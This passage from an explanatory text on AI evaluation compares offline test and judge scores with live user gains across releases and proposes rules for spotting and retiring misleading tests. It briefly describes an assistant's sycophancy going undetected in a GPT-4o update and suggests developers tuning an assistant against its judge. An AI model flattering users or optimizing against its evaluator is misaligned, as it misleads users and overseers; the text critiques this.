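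The judge's rating worked about as well at first, overstating the live gain by 1 or 2 points in the first three releases. In the last three it was wrong by 6, 7 and 9 points. Perhaps the developers began to tune the assistant against the judge after the third release. The correlation over all six releases is −0.25, but the 95% interval runs from about −0.88 to 0.70 because there are so few releases. The growing error is therefore the more useful warning.

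Some disagreement is only noise. If the offline gain has a standard error of 2.5 points and the live gain has one of 1 point, the difference between them has a standard error of

√(2.5² + 1²) = 2.7 points.

The team doesn't need to explain a gap of 2 points, but it should investigate repeated large gaps. It should set a rule for this in advance, such as investigating any test with a gap of more than 5 points in two successive releases. If it can't repair the test, it should stop using the score in release decisions. The old scenarios may still be worth running to catch faults that return.

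The choice of live measure matters as much as how closely the offline tests agree with it. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's offline evaluations and its A/B test both supported launching, and neither detected the model's sycophancy. A team that keeps whichever offline tests best predict thumbs-up votes will gradually build a suite that rewards flattery.

The record is also one-sided, because teams usually run live tests only on versions that did well offline, so they don't learn about good versions that scored poorly. Teams should occasionally run a small live test on a safe version that scored no better than the old one. If users clearly do better with it, the suite fails to measure something they value.
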